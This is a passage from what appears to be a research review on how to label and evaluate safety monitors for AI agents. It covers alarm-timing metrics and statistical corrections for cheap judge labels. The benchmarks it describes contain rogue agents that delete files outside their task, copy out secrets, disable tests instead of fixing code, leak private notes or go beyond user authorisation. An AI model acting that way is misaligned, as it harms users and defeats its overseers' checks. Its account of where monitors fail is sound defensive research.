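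One model wrote these step labels and another checked them, so the results are weak evidence about expert labels. *StepSafe* supports the labelled harm steps by showing that 14 monitors rank almost identically whether they get credit for any alarm or only for alarms in time. That check would detect harm steps labelled too early, because good alarms would then count as late, but it would not detect steps labelled too late. If every harm label were on the final step of its run, every alarm would be in time and the two rankings would be identical.

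### Tens of thousands of slides

Pathology offers the best evidence that episode labels can be enough. A digitised tissue slide can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, and outlining tumours by hand at that scale is too expensive. Researchers therefore cut the slide into tiles and treat it as a bag with one diagnosis. A slide of that size would yield 160,000 tiles measuring 250 pixels a side, many of them blank, and a small tumour might occupy a few dozen. That witness rate, the share of tiles containing tumour, is extremely low by the standards of agent runs.

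Models can still learn from slide-level labels. Campanella and colleagues (2019) trained a multiple-instance model on more than 30,000 slides of prostate, breast and skin tissue, and it separated cancerous from non-cancerous slides with an AUROC of 0.986, according to *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*. Later work has tried to reduce the labeling effort further. Slides usually come with a pathologist's written report, and *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* claims in its title that labels produced without manual annotation work as well.

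Safety data lacks some of what made this possible. The most obvious difference is quantity, since 30,000 slides is 30 times the size of ATBench and nearly 190 times the size of the robot monitors' first training set. Agents can generate more runs quickly, but those runs still need labels. Campanella's labels came from pathologists who had examined the slides, or from structured hospital records of their diagnoses, so medicine had already paid for most of this careful expert work. No comparable profession reads agent runs and records a verdict on them as part of its daily work.

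The any-step rule also suits tissue slides better than agent runs. A slide shows cancer if any part of it does, and a single tile often contains enough to judge it. Healthy slides supply thousands of examples of every ordinary kind of tissue, so a model can learn that those patterns are harmless. In agent runs, an email may be harmless or a serious leak depending on what the agent read ten steps earlier, and some harmless actions may seldom occur in safe runs. Campanella's model also had only two classes to separate and no adversary, whereas unsafe conduct takes many forms and attackers adapt to evade monitors.

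The AUROC of 0.986 is for whole slides, so it corresponds to the test on episode labels, where the episode-trained robot monitor was also competitive in familiar conditions. *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models* (Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen, 2025) addresses the separate problem of finding the tissue behind a slide-level prediction. A pathologist can examine the highlighted region after the model has finished because the slide stays the same, but a monitor that identifies the leaking email after the run has ended is too late to stop it.

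## What tests with episode labels leave unmeasured

That late alarm would count as a success on a test set with one label per run, because the label "unsafe" covers the whole calendar run. A monitor gets full credit for flagging the run at any step and for any reason.

### Two monitors with the same accuracy

Suppose two monitors read the same 100 runs, each eight steps long. In 20 of the runs the agent leaks private notes at step 5, as in the calendar run. The monitors see each proposed action before the agent executes it, and an alarm stops the agent. Both flag 16 of the 20 unsafe runs and 4 of the 80 safe ones, so both have 92% accuracy, 80% precision and 80% recall. Monitor A raises its alarm at step 5 in the unsafe runs it flags, which prevents 16 leaks. Monitor B raises its alarm at step 8, after the leak, so it prevents none.

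*StepShield* introduced three measures that separate such monitors. If r is the first rogue step in a run, d the step of the first alarm and T the last step, they are:

- *Early intervention rate* (EIR) = (rogue runs with d ≤ r) / (all rogue runs)
- *Intervention gap* = average of max(0, d − r)
- *Tokens saved* = 1 − (tokens in steps 1 to d) / (tokens in steps 1 to T)

The table gives these measures for A and B, and for a monitor C that flags the same runs but always at step 1. All steps are assumed to have the same number of tokens, and the last two measures are averages over the 16 unsafe runs caught.

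| Monitor | First alarm | Accuracy | EIR | Intervention gap | Tokens saved | Leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 5 | 92% | 0.80 | 0 | 37.5% | 16 |
| B | Step 8 | 92% | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| C | Step 1 | 92% | 0.80 | 0 | 87.5% | 16 |

Monitor C raises its alarm when the agent opens the calendar, before anything has gone wrong. It is probably reacting to the kind of request, yet it ties with A on two measures and beats it on the third. These formulas penalise late alarms but not premature ones. TRACES's early-detection rate has the same weakness because it counts any alarm before the last step as a success.

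### Coding agents that go rogue

*StepShield* contains 9,213 runs of coding agents. The training set has 639 rogue runs, each paired with a clean run of the same task. The test set has another 639 such pairs and 6,657 ordinary harmless runs, so 8.1% of its runs are rogue. Rogue behaviour includes deleting files outside the task, copying out secrets and switching off tests instead of fixing the code. According to a revised version of the paper, language models generated the runs, and the prompt for each rogue run specified the violation and the step at which it should start. Four authors reviewed the doubtful runs and 20% of the rest, and their agreement on the starting step had a kappa of 0.82.

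The first version compared four monitors. StaticGuard searches for suspicious patterns in the text, ConstraintGuard checks explicit rules, and LLMJudge has GPT-4.1-mini evaluate every step. HybridGuard runs the pattern and rule checks first and calls the language model only when their results are uncertain.

| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 | Rogue runs caught | EIR | Share of caught runs flagged in time | Intervention gap |
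|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 56% | 0.41 | 31% | 0.26 | 85% | 0.42 |
| ConstraintGuard | 50% | 0.29 | 20% | 0.18 | 88% | 0.25 |
| LLMJudge | 63% | 0.63 | 63% | 0.59 | 94% | 0.20 |
| HybridGuard | 66% | 0.62 | 55% | 0.41 | 74% | 0.85 |

(The shares of runs caught follow from accuracy and F1 if half the runs were rogue, which fits the false-alarm rates in the revised version.)

LLMJudge's EIR is 2.3 times StaticGuard's, although their accuracies differ by only seven points. Accuracy can't reveal this gap, as the paper concludes, but recall reveals most of it. LLMJudge catches about twice as many rogue runs as StaticGuard, while its share of caught runs flagged in time is only 1.1 times as high. HybridGuard is a better example of what episode labels leave unmeasured. It has the highest accuracy of the four monitors, but it flags about a quarter of its caught runs too late and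 has the largest intervention gap.

This split between catching and timing depends on the first version's figures having been calculated with its stated formula. The revised version gives the same 0.59 and 0.26 for the paired runs but defines the measure differently, as the share of caught rogue runs in which an alarm comes at the rogue step or up to three steps later.

The revised version also tests the monitors on 216 new runs, half of them rogue. StaticGuard caught 86% of the rogue runs and LLMJudge caught 95%. StaticGuard's alarms came five steps before the violation on average. Its EIR under the new definition was 0.23, compared with 0.89 for LLMJudge and 0.24 for flagging every run at a random step. Episode labels would have been enough to rule out StaticGuard here, because it also flagged 78% of the clean runs, but they could not have shown that its correct detections were badly timed.

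### Alarms that come too early

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures premature alarms directly. Each of its 1,139 runs has two marked turns, one where the first sign of risk appears and one where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A well-timed alarm is raised at or after the first marked turn and before the second, and the monitor must also name the right kind of risk.

GPT-4o did best of 16 models, stopping at the right time in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.44%. Every run in the benchmark contains a hazard, so a test with episode labels would have counted the premature stops as correct detections. Its results would also not have shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped too early in 64.3% of runs, compared with 31.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

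GPT-4o's first place calls for some caution because GPT-4o also wrote the first set of labels. A second model and then human reviewers checked those labels, and the reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the model-generated annotations. The tested models are also old by now, since the newest dates from late 2025.

*StepSafe* reports results for newer models. It counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm.

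| Model | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the harm labels, yet it failed to stop a fifth of the unsafe runs when it had to judge them step by step. The labels therefore seem to rely on hindsight that a live monitor lacks.

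This measure, too, penalises only late alarms, so its close correlation with plain detection (r = 0.982) cannot show whether episode labels also rank monitors correctly on premature alarms. Premature alarms were by far the more common timing error in PASTABench. *StepSafe* reports that its own 4-billion-parameter monitor stopped 59.1% of unsafe runs at the harmful action or one action before it, stopped 19.5% earlier than that, and missed 21.3%.

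### Finding the step

*HINTBench* tests whether a model can locate a fault in a run as well as detect it. It covers runs in which the agent goes wrong without being attacked. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the calendar run, an agent reschedules a meeting and sends private notes to the wrong contact.

The benchmark has 596 runs, of which 430 are unsafe. Sixty of the 596, half safe and half unsafe, are reconstructions of patterns from audits of office agents. The other 536 are synthetic. A language model generated safe runs from 30 hand-written environments, such as banking and travel booking. To make an unsafe run, a model chose one to three points in a safe run, changed what the agent did or reported there, and wrote a complete run around the changes. The planted faults are therefore in the agent's own conduct, and the builders know which steps contain them.

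Three annotators then independently accepted or rejected each of 1,147 candidate runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. The builders kept the 685 candidates that all three accepted and drew the 536 synthetic runs from those.

The runs average 24.0 steps, but *HINTBench* counts every message as a step. In its published examples, the agent writes every second message, so 24 messages are about 12 steps if a step is an action with its observation. That is still more than twice the length of ATBench's runs.

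The table shows results for the synthetic runs. The score in the first row is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. The other rows give the F1 score for faulty steps, counting a predicted step as correct if it is within three messages of the marked one.

| Task | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the run unsafe? | 91.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 80.1 |
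| Which step? | 89.6 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Which step, and which of 5 fault types? | 81.6 | 45.9 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| Which step, and which of 12 fault types? | 73.2 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 33.6 | 33.7 |

The first two rows use different scores, so the difference between them isn't meaningful for a single model. Comparing models with people is more informative. People score almost the same on both tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 21 points lower on the second.

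Even a score of 59.4 is less impressive than it looks, because the tolerance is generous. Three messages either way usually covers the faulty action and the actions just before and after it, or 3 of the roughly 12 actions in a run. Unsafe runs have 2.3 marked steps on average. In an unsafe run with two faults far apart, someone who knew the run was unsafe and picked two of the agent's actions at random would find each fault 45% of the time and get an F1 of about 45. The models had a harder task, since they also lost points for flagging safe runs and passing unsafe ones, but the useful range of this score still starts well above zero.

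The scores for fault type probably understate what the models can do. Each faulty step is labelled with only one type, and when several fit, the annotators chose by a fixed order of priority. The models' prompts did not include the full order, while the human evaluators had trained on the annotation guidelines. Some of the gap between 36.1 and 73.2 therefore reflects the human evaluators' knowledge of the labelling convention.

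A verdict on the whole run also doesn't show which types of fault a model tends to miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 25% of the faults in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, but 64% of those in which the agent made unsupported or incorrect claims about external facts. Many unsafe runs contain more than one fault, so a model can flag a run because of one fault and overlook another.

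### Cutting the run after the first fault

*HINTBench* approximated the position of a live monitor by cutting all 400 synthetic unsafe runs right after the first risky action and mixing them with 400 prefixes of safe runs. The best model scored 64.4. The table compares these results with those from a version of the whole-run test that also has equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs.

| Model | Score, whole runs | Score, prefixes | Unsafe runs flagged, whole | Unsafe runs flagged, prefixes |
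|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 64.4 | 87.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 81.6 | 60.5 | 72.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 85.5% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.5 scores more than nine points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whole runs, but the two are level on prefixes. A developer who chose a live monitor by its score on whole runs would have rejected GPT-5.5 for a weakness it doesn't show on prefixes, which are what a live monitor has to judge.

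Some of the drop on prefixes occurs because a whole run often contains two or three faults, which gives the model several chances to notice one. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed each fault independently 40% of the time, it would flag roughly two thirds of whole unsafe runs. It flagged 87.5%, so later evidence probably also helped, such as a tool's error message followed by the agent's claim of success. A monitor that has to stop the first fault gets neither the extra chances nor the later evidence.

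### The effect of keeping only unanimous cases

The annotators disagreed on 331 of *HINTBench*'s 1,147 candidates (29%), and none of these entered the benchmark. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable, but it also favours people over models. Three trained people found every remaining synthetic run convincing, and the human evaluators had trained with the annotators, but nobody filtered the runs for clarity to a model.

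The evaluators classified 93% of the synthetic runs correctly. If the benchmark had included the disputed candidates along with the 685 accepted ones, and the evaluators had done no better than chance on the disputed ones, their accuracy would have been roughly 79%. This assumption is pessimistic, since annotators may have rejected some candidates because they were incoherent, not because the label was in doubt. The models would probably have scored lower too, but the gap between people and models on ordinary, unfiltered runs is likely smaller than the published gap.

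The kappa of 0.54 also measures agreement on whether to accept a run, not on which step was faulty. The evaluators' score of 89.6, which they reached without seeing the marked steps, is better evidence about steps. It is far above the 40% of LongRCA's pairs that chose the same step, but LongRCA's runs were much longer, its faults arose naturally, and answers had to match exactly.

Timing tests filter their runs in a similar way. When reviewers cannot identify a reliable first hazard step, Lin and colleagues keep the run in the overall score but exclude it from the timing measures, and *StepSafe* does much the same. A timing score needs a definite time to compare with, but excluding these runs means that it covers only those where the right moment is clear. Monitors probably do worse on the others.

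### Where location does not matter

Many tests don't need step labels. A leak at step 5 and a leak at step 50 count the same when a company estimates how often its agent leaks data, compares two agents, or chooses a monitor to review finished runs. Step labels would make these tests more expensive and introduce labeling errors of their own.

Timing measures are especially sensitive to such errors. A monitor that always raises its alarm exactly at the violation has an EIR of 1 under StepShield's original formula. If annotators place the violation one step too early in 10% of the runs, its EIR falls to 0.90, even though its behavior is the same. HINTBench's tolerance of three messages would keep these errors from affecting the score, but it would also accept about a quarter of the run as correct for each fault.

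Even for live monitors, the evidence against episode labels is mixed. Whole-run scores in *HINTBench* predict performance on prefixes poorly, but the episode-level score in *StepSafe* ranks monitors almost exactly as the timing score does. This may be because HINTBench's models judged each run after it had finished, while StepSafe's monitors judged one proposed action at a time, and a run counted as flagged if the monitor intervened at any step. A developer with only episode labels can use StepSafe's procedure without any extra labelling, which removes the advantage of hindsight. However, the developer still couldn't tell when a monitor raised an alarm too early in an unsafe run.

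Episode labels can also help to show why a monitor raises an alarm, if the test set contains matched runs. *StepSafe* paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. The untrained Qwen3-4B was 64.2% accurate across the full test, but it classified both runs correctly in only 36.4% of the pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55.0%. In many cases, it was evidently reacting to the task rather than to what the agent did. The trained monitor classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs. Sun and colleagues tested whether models rely on words that suggest danger by replacing those words with neutral ones. The leading closed models still followed how the risk developed, but the performance of open-weight models largely collapsed.

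Episode labels may even suit one kind of harm better than step labels do: harm an agent causes by failing to do something it was obliged to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models and their benchmarks mainly check whether the agent performs a forbidden action. Suppose the calendar agent had leaked nothing and moved the meeting correctly, but never told Anna Berg. No single action would be wrong, and the failure would be certain only once the run had ended. An episode label can record that omission, but an annotator labelling steps would have no obvious step to mark.

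## Correcting cheap labels with a small expert sample

A script, a model judge and a person reading quickly will each mislabel some episodes. An expert who reads a few hundred of the same episodes can measure how often that happens. The expert's labels may also correct an estimate based on the original labels, depending on how the researchers chose the episodes and what they want to know.

### False flags when unsafe runs are rare

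Two numbers describe how often a labeller errs. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of unsafe episodes it flags. *Specificity* is the share of safe episodes it passes. The chance that a flagged episode is actually unsafe also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all episodes that are unsafe, as the ATBench example showed.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are unsafe, and a model judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

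| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.9% of the runs, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of its flags are right (90 of 585).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the share of runs flagged should be

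p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, which recovers the 1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

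Even with a J of 0.85, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot, because the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers. The judge flags 5.85% of runs, and false flags alone should account for about 5% of runs. The table shows the effect of assuming a specificity of 95% when the true figure in these runs is one percentage point higher or lower.

| True specificity | Runs flagged | Estimate assuming 95% |
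|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6.84% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 4.86% | −0.2% |

Corrected rates can be negative in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a store's catalogue. For MovieLens, a film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity rested on only three human-labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

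A project therefore needs to know how precise its corrected estimate is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of cheap labels, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ safe runs, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsafe runs. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

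Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe, and experts label 100 safe and 100 unsafe runs to measure the judge's error rates. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate then has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues recommend an unequal split, which under their rule would be about 184 safe and 16 unsafe runs, and this lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. But if the experts labeled 200 random runs without using the judge, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

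Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than experts alone, given unlimited cheap labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed the following values:

| True rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% |

None of the seven model judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's win rates but left 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

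### Error rates from a different kind of run

Researchers often validate a judge on a balanced set and then use it where unsafe runs are rare. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 210 office tasks while varying the messages from a simulated supervisor and colleagues and the agent's stored memories. Separate model judges labelled the runs for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations and work that fell short without good reason. Three experts checked each judge on 100 safe and 100 unsafe runs, and the judges were 98%, 97.5% and 95% accurate.

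The reported rates are the shares of runs that the judges flagged, and some are very low. For example, GPT-5.2's disclosure rate was 1.7% when its stored memories favoured caution. The disclosure judge made four errors on its 200 validation runs. If two of them were false flags, the 95% interval for its false-flag rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so every disclosure counted in the 1.7% could have been a false flag.

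The large effects are more reliable. The third judge's accuracy and F1 imply that it wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of its 100 safe runs, which gives a J of about 0.90. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a hostile one raised the share of runs this judge flagged by 34.7 points. Dividing by J would raise the estimated effect to about 39 points, if the judge has the same error rates under both kinds of supervisor.

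That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what he would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge, with and without various corrections.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
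|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (described below), separate expert labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the uncorrected difference by a single J, which here gives −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points. The uncorrected difference was already wrong, and the correction made it much worse, with an interval that appeared to confirm it. The same correction gave −21.8 points with a second judge. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this misleading result, but the interval was too wide to use.

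A company that compares two agents could make the same error if its judge labels one agent's logs more reliably than the other's. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero is a warning against using the same error rates for both models. A difference near zero is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically level.

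### Adding the experts' average correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of n runs from the same population as the N runs with only cheap labels. The estimate is

(average cheap label over N runs) + (average of expert label minus cheap label over n runs)

An unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0, so a false flag contributes −1 to the second average and a miss contributes +1. The variance is

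s²(expert − cheap) / n + s²(cheap) / N

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If experts and the cheap labeller nearly always agree, the first term is small. If they often disagree, it can be larger than the variance of the expert labels themselves.

Suppose a cheap labeller has flagged 12% of 10,000 runs, and experts read 300 more, of which it also flags 12%. The experts disagree with it on 21 of the 300 runs: 15 false flags and 6 misses. The average difference is (6 − 15) / 300, or −3 points, so the estimate falls from 12% to 9%. The variance of the differences is 21/300 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the standard error is

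√(0.0691/300 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) = 1.55 points

The 300 expert labels alone would give the same estimate of 9%, with a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/300) = 1.65 points. The 10,000 cheap labels therefore reduce the standard error by only 6%, about as much as 40 more expert labels would. A million more cheap labels would lower it only to 1.52 points.

If the experts disagree with the cheap labels on just 6 runs, with 5 false flags and 1 miss, the estimate is 10.7% and its standard error is 0.88 percentage points, compared with 1.78 for the expert labels alone. With the cheap labels, the 300 expert labels now give the same precision as more than 1,200 expert labels alone. Agreement with the experts rose only from 93% to 98%, but kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.90, which better reflects how much the cheap labels improve precision.

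Cheap labels can also make the estimate worse. With 25 disagreements (17 false flags and 8 misses), the standard error would be 1.69 points, so the project would do better to discard the cheap labels. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the cheap labels a weight λ:

(average expert label) + λ × (average cheap label over N runs − average cheap label over n runs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the expert labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for yes/no labels. The best weight is about 0.54 in the case with 21 disagreements and 0.83 in the case with 6.

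| Standard error, in points | 21 disagreements | 6 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.55 | 0.88 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.29 | 0.82 |

The tuned weight, λ, helps most when the labeller is mediocre. With enough expert labels to choose λ reliably, PPI++ is no worse than using expert labels alone. When cheap labels are plentiful, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is about 1 − ρ² times that of the expert-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. Each expert label is then as informative as about five used alone if the correlation is 0.9, but only 1.1 if it is 0.3.

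When harm is rare, that correlation can be low even for a judge with respectable error rates, because false flags on safe runs outnumber correct flags. In the example where 1% of runs are unsafe, the judge's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity give a correlation of only 0.36. With 300 expert labels, the standard error would be 0.57 percentage points using the expert labels alone, 1.29 using plain prediction-powered inference and 0.54 using PPI++, so the judge's labels add little precision even with PPI++.

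Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested these methods on R-Judge, using its annotators' labels as the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, labelled 65.5% of the runs unsafe, while the annotators labelled 52.5% unsafe. In each of 1,000 trials, Martinon and colleagues revealed 100 random human labels and hid the rest.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
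|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 | 143 |
| PPI++, runs chosen by judge's uncertainty | 13.5 | 148 |
| PPI++, runs divided by application domain | 13.1 | 157 |
| Judge's labels alone | 6.6 | – |

The first four methods produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judge's own interval was the narrowest, but it almost always missed the true rate because it was centred 13 points too high. The gain from 100 labels to about 150 is modest. R-Judge is also a favourable test of the method because about half its runs are unsafe.

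Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, even plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. However, prediction-powered inference requires the expert sample to have the same base rate as the runs being estimated. Suppose a project measures its judge on a balanced set, again with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The judge flags 47.5% of that set instead of the true 50%, so the experts' average correction is +2.5 points. Adding this to the 5.85% flagged in deployment gives an estimate of 8.35%, when the true rate is 1%.

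Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%, because it uses only the two error rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in a test where the share of positive labels differed between the expert sample and the runs being scored. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own calibration method was off by up to 14. A project with a random expert sample should use PPI++. A project with only a balanced benchmark has to use Rogan–Gladen and assume that the error rates are the same on its own runs, which the biology comparison shows may be false.

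### Reading every flag and some of the rest

When unsafe runs are rare, a random sample spends most of the experts' time on harmless ones. In *two-stage reading*, experts read every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of unsafe runs is

(unsafe runs found among the flags) + (number of unflagged runs) × (unsafe share in the unflagged sample)

In the example with 10,000 runs, the experts would read all 585 flagged runs and find 90 unsafe ones. If they also read 300 of the 9,415 unflagged runs, for a total of 885, the standard error of the estimated unsafe rate would be about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.33 if they had read 885 runs chosen at random. False flags add reading time in this design, but they no longer distort the estimate.

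The unflagged sample is the weak point because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged runs are unsafe, so experts who check 300 of them have a 73% chance of finding none. If a share m of unflagged runs is unsafe, the chance of drawing 300 safe ones is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. Experts who find no unsafe runs can therefore say only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of the unflagged runs are unsafe.

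One per cent of 9,415 runs is 94, more than the 90 that the judge caught, so the overall unsafe rate could be as high as 1.8% and the judge's sensitivity as low as 49%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the experts would have to read about 3,000 runs without finding an unsafe one. If they instead find one unsafe run among the 300, it represents about 31 of the 9,415, and the estimated unsafe rate rises from 0.9% to 1.2%. Anyone reporting such a result should include the interval, because a single run can change the estimate by a third.

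A second cheap labeller can make it more efficient to find harm that the first one missed. If the first is a judge that checks messages, the second could be a script that checks for changed permissions, and experts could read every run that either one flagged. Experts would still need to read a random sample of the remaining runs, because neither labeller provides evidence about harm that both miss.

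### Choosing what the experts read

Experts can read a larger share of some kinds of run than others, as long as each run's probability of selection is known. A run with a 50% chance of selection then counts twice in the estimate, and a run with a 2% chance counts 50 times. Without these weights, the estimate would be skewed toward the kinds of run that were more likely to be selected.

One way to set the probabilities is *stratified sampling*, which divides the runs into groups, such as email tasks and coding tasks, and samples from each. Martinon and colleagues' software includes two rules for dividing the expert readings among the groups. The first makes the number of readings in each group proportional to the group's size. The second, Neyman allocation, makes it proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its cheap labels, so experts read more runs from groups where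 those labels vary more.

Neyman allocation is efficient if the cheap labels vary where the true labels do, but it can miss errors in a group where the judge gives every run the same label. If a judge flags 20% of the email runs and none of the coding runs, the standard deviation of its coding labels is zero, so the rule assigns no coding runs to experts. Yet the judge may have passed every coding run because it cannot interpret firewall commands. A minimum number of expert labels per group would guard against this. Martinon and colleagues suggest at least 50 per group for their standard intervals, although their R-Judge test had only 20 per domain on average.

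*Active sampling* favors runs the judge is uncertain about. In the R-Judge test, the judge rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and experts were more likely to read runs with low ratings. This worked slightly less well than dividing the runs by domain, which needs no confidence rating. The main risk is that the judge is confident but wrong. If experts read confident cases with a probability of 2% and find an unsafe run that the judge missed, that single run adds 50 unsafe runs to the estimate. Again, setting a minimum probability limits this effect.

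*Causal Judge Evaluation* puts the price of an expert label at about 16 times that of a judge's score, while Martinon and colleagues expect a ratio of 100 to 1,000 for agent runs. At either ratio, a project can usually afford a cheap label for every run, so the main decision is how many runs the experts read. A small pilot can inform that decision by showing how often the two kinds of label disagree.

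If the experts count failed attempts as unsafe, they need to name a fault step only in the runs they judge unsafe. In the two-stage example, using the reading times assumed earlier, 885 careful verdicts take 370 hours, and naming the fault step in 90 runs adds about 15 hours.

Those 90 runs are useful examples for fixing the agent, but they make a poor test set for a step-level monitor because they contain only faults that the cheap labeller detected. A fair test also needs the unsafe runs found in the unflagged sample, with their higher weights. If that sample contains too few unsafe runs, the project team has to read more unflagged runs, because adding step labels to the flagged ones won't reveal the faults that the labeller missed.

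Experts can also read segments to check a monitor's alarms. A random sample of alarms, each shown with the steps before it, is enough to estimate how many are right. Estimating how many unsafe steps the monitor missed is much harder. If 10,000 runs of 24 steps produce 1,000 alarms in total, 239,000 steps have no alarm. Even if experts found no unsafe step in a random 300 of them, the monitor could still have missed almost 2,400. It is more efficient to find unsafe runs first and then search within them. As with step labels, the sample size for calculating uncertainty is the number of runs, not segments.

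### Keeping the expert labels independent

These corrections assume that the cheap labeller performs the same on the expert sample as on the other runs. That assumption fails if developers use the sample to train the judge or adjust its prompt. Suppose a judge has learned the expert labels for all 300 runs in the sample. Its labels then match the experts' labels on those runs, so the correction is zero and the estimate keeps all of the judge's bias on the other runs.

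The simplest remedy is to set aside separate expert labels for the correction, as Luo and colleagues did in *Workerville*. They kept the validation runs out of the judges' stored examples and had different experts label the two sets. When expert labels are too scarce to divide, a project can use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. This method trains several models, each on a different part of the expert sample, and corrects each model with the labels left out of its training. Zrnic and Candès found that it gives more precise results than setting aside a fixed part of the sample for training.

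The experts also have to judge without seeing the cheap label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges the risk of anchoring. In the example with 21 disagreements, suppose the experts saw the cheap labels and accepted half of the false flags and half of the misses. The correction would shrink from −3 to −1.5 points, and the estimate would be 10.5% instead of 9%. The standard error would also shrink, so the less accurate estimate would look more precise.

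### What no correction mends

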